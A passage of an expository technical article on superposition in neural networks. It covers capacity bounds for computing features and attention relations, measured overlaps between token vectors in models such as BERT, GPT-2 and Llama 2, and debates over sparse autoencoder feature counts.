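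These widths don't count the 500 billion units that produce the outputs. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, also require the outputs to fit into a layer of n neurons. Their network computes a given list of m′ ANDs of pairs of the m inputs, with at most two inputs active at once.

The lower bound comes from the counting argument for a memory with finitely many states. There are about (m²/2)^m′ possible lists, so the parameters must hold at least about m′·log₂(m²/2) bits. If each weight has a constant number of bits and the weight matrices are n by n, the network needs at least on the order of m′ log m′ parameters and √(m′ log m′) neurons. A network with n neurons can therefore compute at most on the order of n²/log n features.

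The bound still holds if the network may be wrong on a fraction ε of the inputs. Adler and Shavit then count only the functions in a packing, a set in which any two functions differ on more than 2ε of the inputs.

The table compares a width sufficient for storage with a width necessary for computation. It assumes m = m′, eight-bit weights and a network with a single square weight matrix.

| Features | Width for directions with overlaps below 0.1 | Least width to compute as many ANDs |
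|---|---|---|
| 10^6 | 5,500 | 2,200 |
| 10^9 | 8,300 | 86,000 |
| 10^12 | 11,000 | 3,100,000 |

At a million features, the computing bound is smaller than the storage bound, so it adds no further requirement. At a trillion features, it is nearly 300 times larger.

Adler and Shavit also construct networks that use on the order of √m′·log m′ neurons, within a factor of √(log m′) of the lower bound. Each output is assigned a random set of neurons, called its code. The network sends both of the output's inputs to every neuron in the code, so each neuron receives 0, 1 or 2. Subtracting 1 and applying the ReLU leaves a positive value only when both inputs are active. Codes of different outputs overlap slightly, so the network averages over each code and applies a threshold to remove the resulting noise. Inputs that appear in many outputs cause too much interference for this method, so the construction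 handles them separately. Later work by Adler, Dan Alistarh and Shavit found similar codes in small networks trained by gradient descent.

The number of neurons grows by a factor of order v·2^v·log m if v inputs can be active instead of two. For v = 10, the first two factors alone come to about 10,000, so the construction gives little information about networks with many active features. Another construction, by Kaarel Hänni and colleagues, handles about d^1.5 features at width d. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) attributes the nearly quadratic capacity of Adler and Shavit's networks to the threshold after each stage.

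Attention layers face a similar limit. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (Adler, 2025) analyzes the task of storing which tokens should attend to which others. The total size of the keys across all heads must grow in proportion to the number of stored relations divided by the model width, up to logarithmic factors. Splitting the same total among more heads reduces interference, even when each token has only one target. In Adler's experiments, accuracy rose sharply near the predicted size, and the advantage of several heads persisted in a one-layer transformer trained on frozen GPT-2 embeddings.

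### Overlaps in trained models

Researchers cannot list all of a model's features, so several studies measure the vectors that represent tokens instead. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) examined the output vectors in four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia) with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The mean squared overlap between these vectors fell roughly in inverse proportion to the width d. The paper fitted the part of the loss that depends on model size as 1/d^α and found α = 0.91 ± 0.04. Its toy models predict α = 1 when a network represents all its features as overlapping vectors.

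The overlap result is weak evidence about what training does, because random unit vectors also have a mean squared overlap of exactly 1/d, and the Welch bound is nearly as high when there are many more tokens than dimensions. The exponent is more informative, but wider models in these families are usually also deeper, and Liu and colleagues expect depth to account for part of the loss.

Input vectors are often far from perpendicular. Luisto found an average overlap of 0.44 in one version of BERT-base and 0.27 in the smallest GPT-2, compared with 0.06 in T5-small. Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, scored dozens of models by the mean overlap plus two standard deviations. The models fell into two groups, one above 0.2 and the other below 0.1. Nearly all the models above 0.2 use the same matrix for reading and writing tokens. Among those below 0.1, wider models tended to have smaller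 overlaps.

Guha also estimated how many directions fit at a model's measured tolerance. He optimised sets of up to 32,000 vectors to reduce their largest overlap and fitted a formula to the results. For Llama 2 7B, with a tolerance of 0.0645, the formula gives about 40 million directions. This figure is uncertain because it extrapolates more than a thousandfold beyond the fitted sets, and Guha's simpler formula, which fits the same data almost as well, gives about 2.2 billion.

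Millions of token pairs in Llama 2 7B overlap by more than the tolerance, so it is also not a limit on overlaps. The same measure would give only about 0.03 for random vectors of that width. Guha concludes from the model's 32,000 tokens that training packs vectors much more tightly than chance, but he compares a typical overlap in the model with the largest overlap among random vectors. He presents the capacity as a geometric upper limit that is more useful for comparing models than as an absolute number, and he leaves open whether the same tolerance applies to features.

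### Feature counts and objections to the direction picture

Sparse autoencoders search for features directly by learning a long list of directions and approximating each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few of them. In 2024 Anthropic researchers used them to extract about 12 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, and thought the full number was likely orders of magnitude larger. The researcher chooses the length of the list, so that length doesn't measure how many features the model has.

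*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) estimates an effective number of features from how evenly an autoencoder's activity spreads over its features. Training networks against small adversarial changes in the input reduced this number when the task was hard for the size of the network, but could increase it when the task was easy. If overlaps between features made networks vulnerable to such changes, the training should always reduce the number.

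Critics object that autoencoders find different features depending on their size and even the random seed, which would be strange if the network had one true list of features. A broad feature in a small autoencoder also seems to split into several narrow ones in a larger autoencoder.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that there can be a single true list despite this variation. They prove that if the features are sparse and occur in enough combinations, any shorter list that describes the activations exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many features at once. They also show that, under further assumptions, larger autoencoders recover more of the list, starting with the most common features.

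To test this, they trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features on two text-embedding models of width 3,072 and 4,096. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-feature autoencoders had a close match (an overlap of at least 0.7) in every larger autoencoder. Autoencoders trained on different datasets shared 26% to 59% of their directions, compared with a median of 1% for principal components, a standard alternative. Some broad features disappeared at medium sizes and returned at larger ones. They no longer disappeared when the smaller autoencoders could use more features at once, which suggests that splitting may come from too strict a limit on how many features can be active.

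These results support a shared set of directions for common features, but they don't explain about 30% of the smaller autoencoders' directions. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the strength of their uniqueness theorem could count as evidence against the hypothesis it assumes.

Another objection is that the directions don't need to be nearly perpendicular, as Garg and colleagues show. Adding the same large vector to every direction makes them all point almost the same way, but probes that are nearly perpendicular to the added vector can still read each feature. The high average overlaps in BERT therefore don't prove that its features interfere. However, if all directions and probes must have length close to 1, the directions must be nearly perpendicular.

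Some features may also not be single directions. In 2025 Joshua Engels and colleagues reported that language models represent the days of the week and the months of the year as points on a circle, which takes two dimensions. If every feature needed its own plane, at most half as many would fit at a given tolerance, since each plane contains two perpendicular directions.
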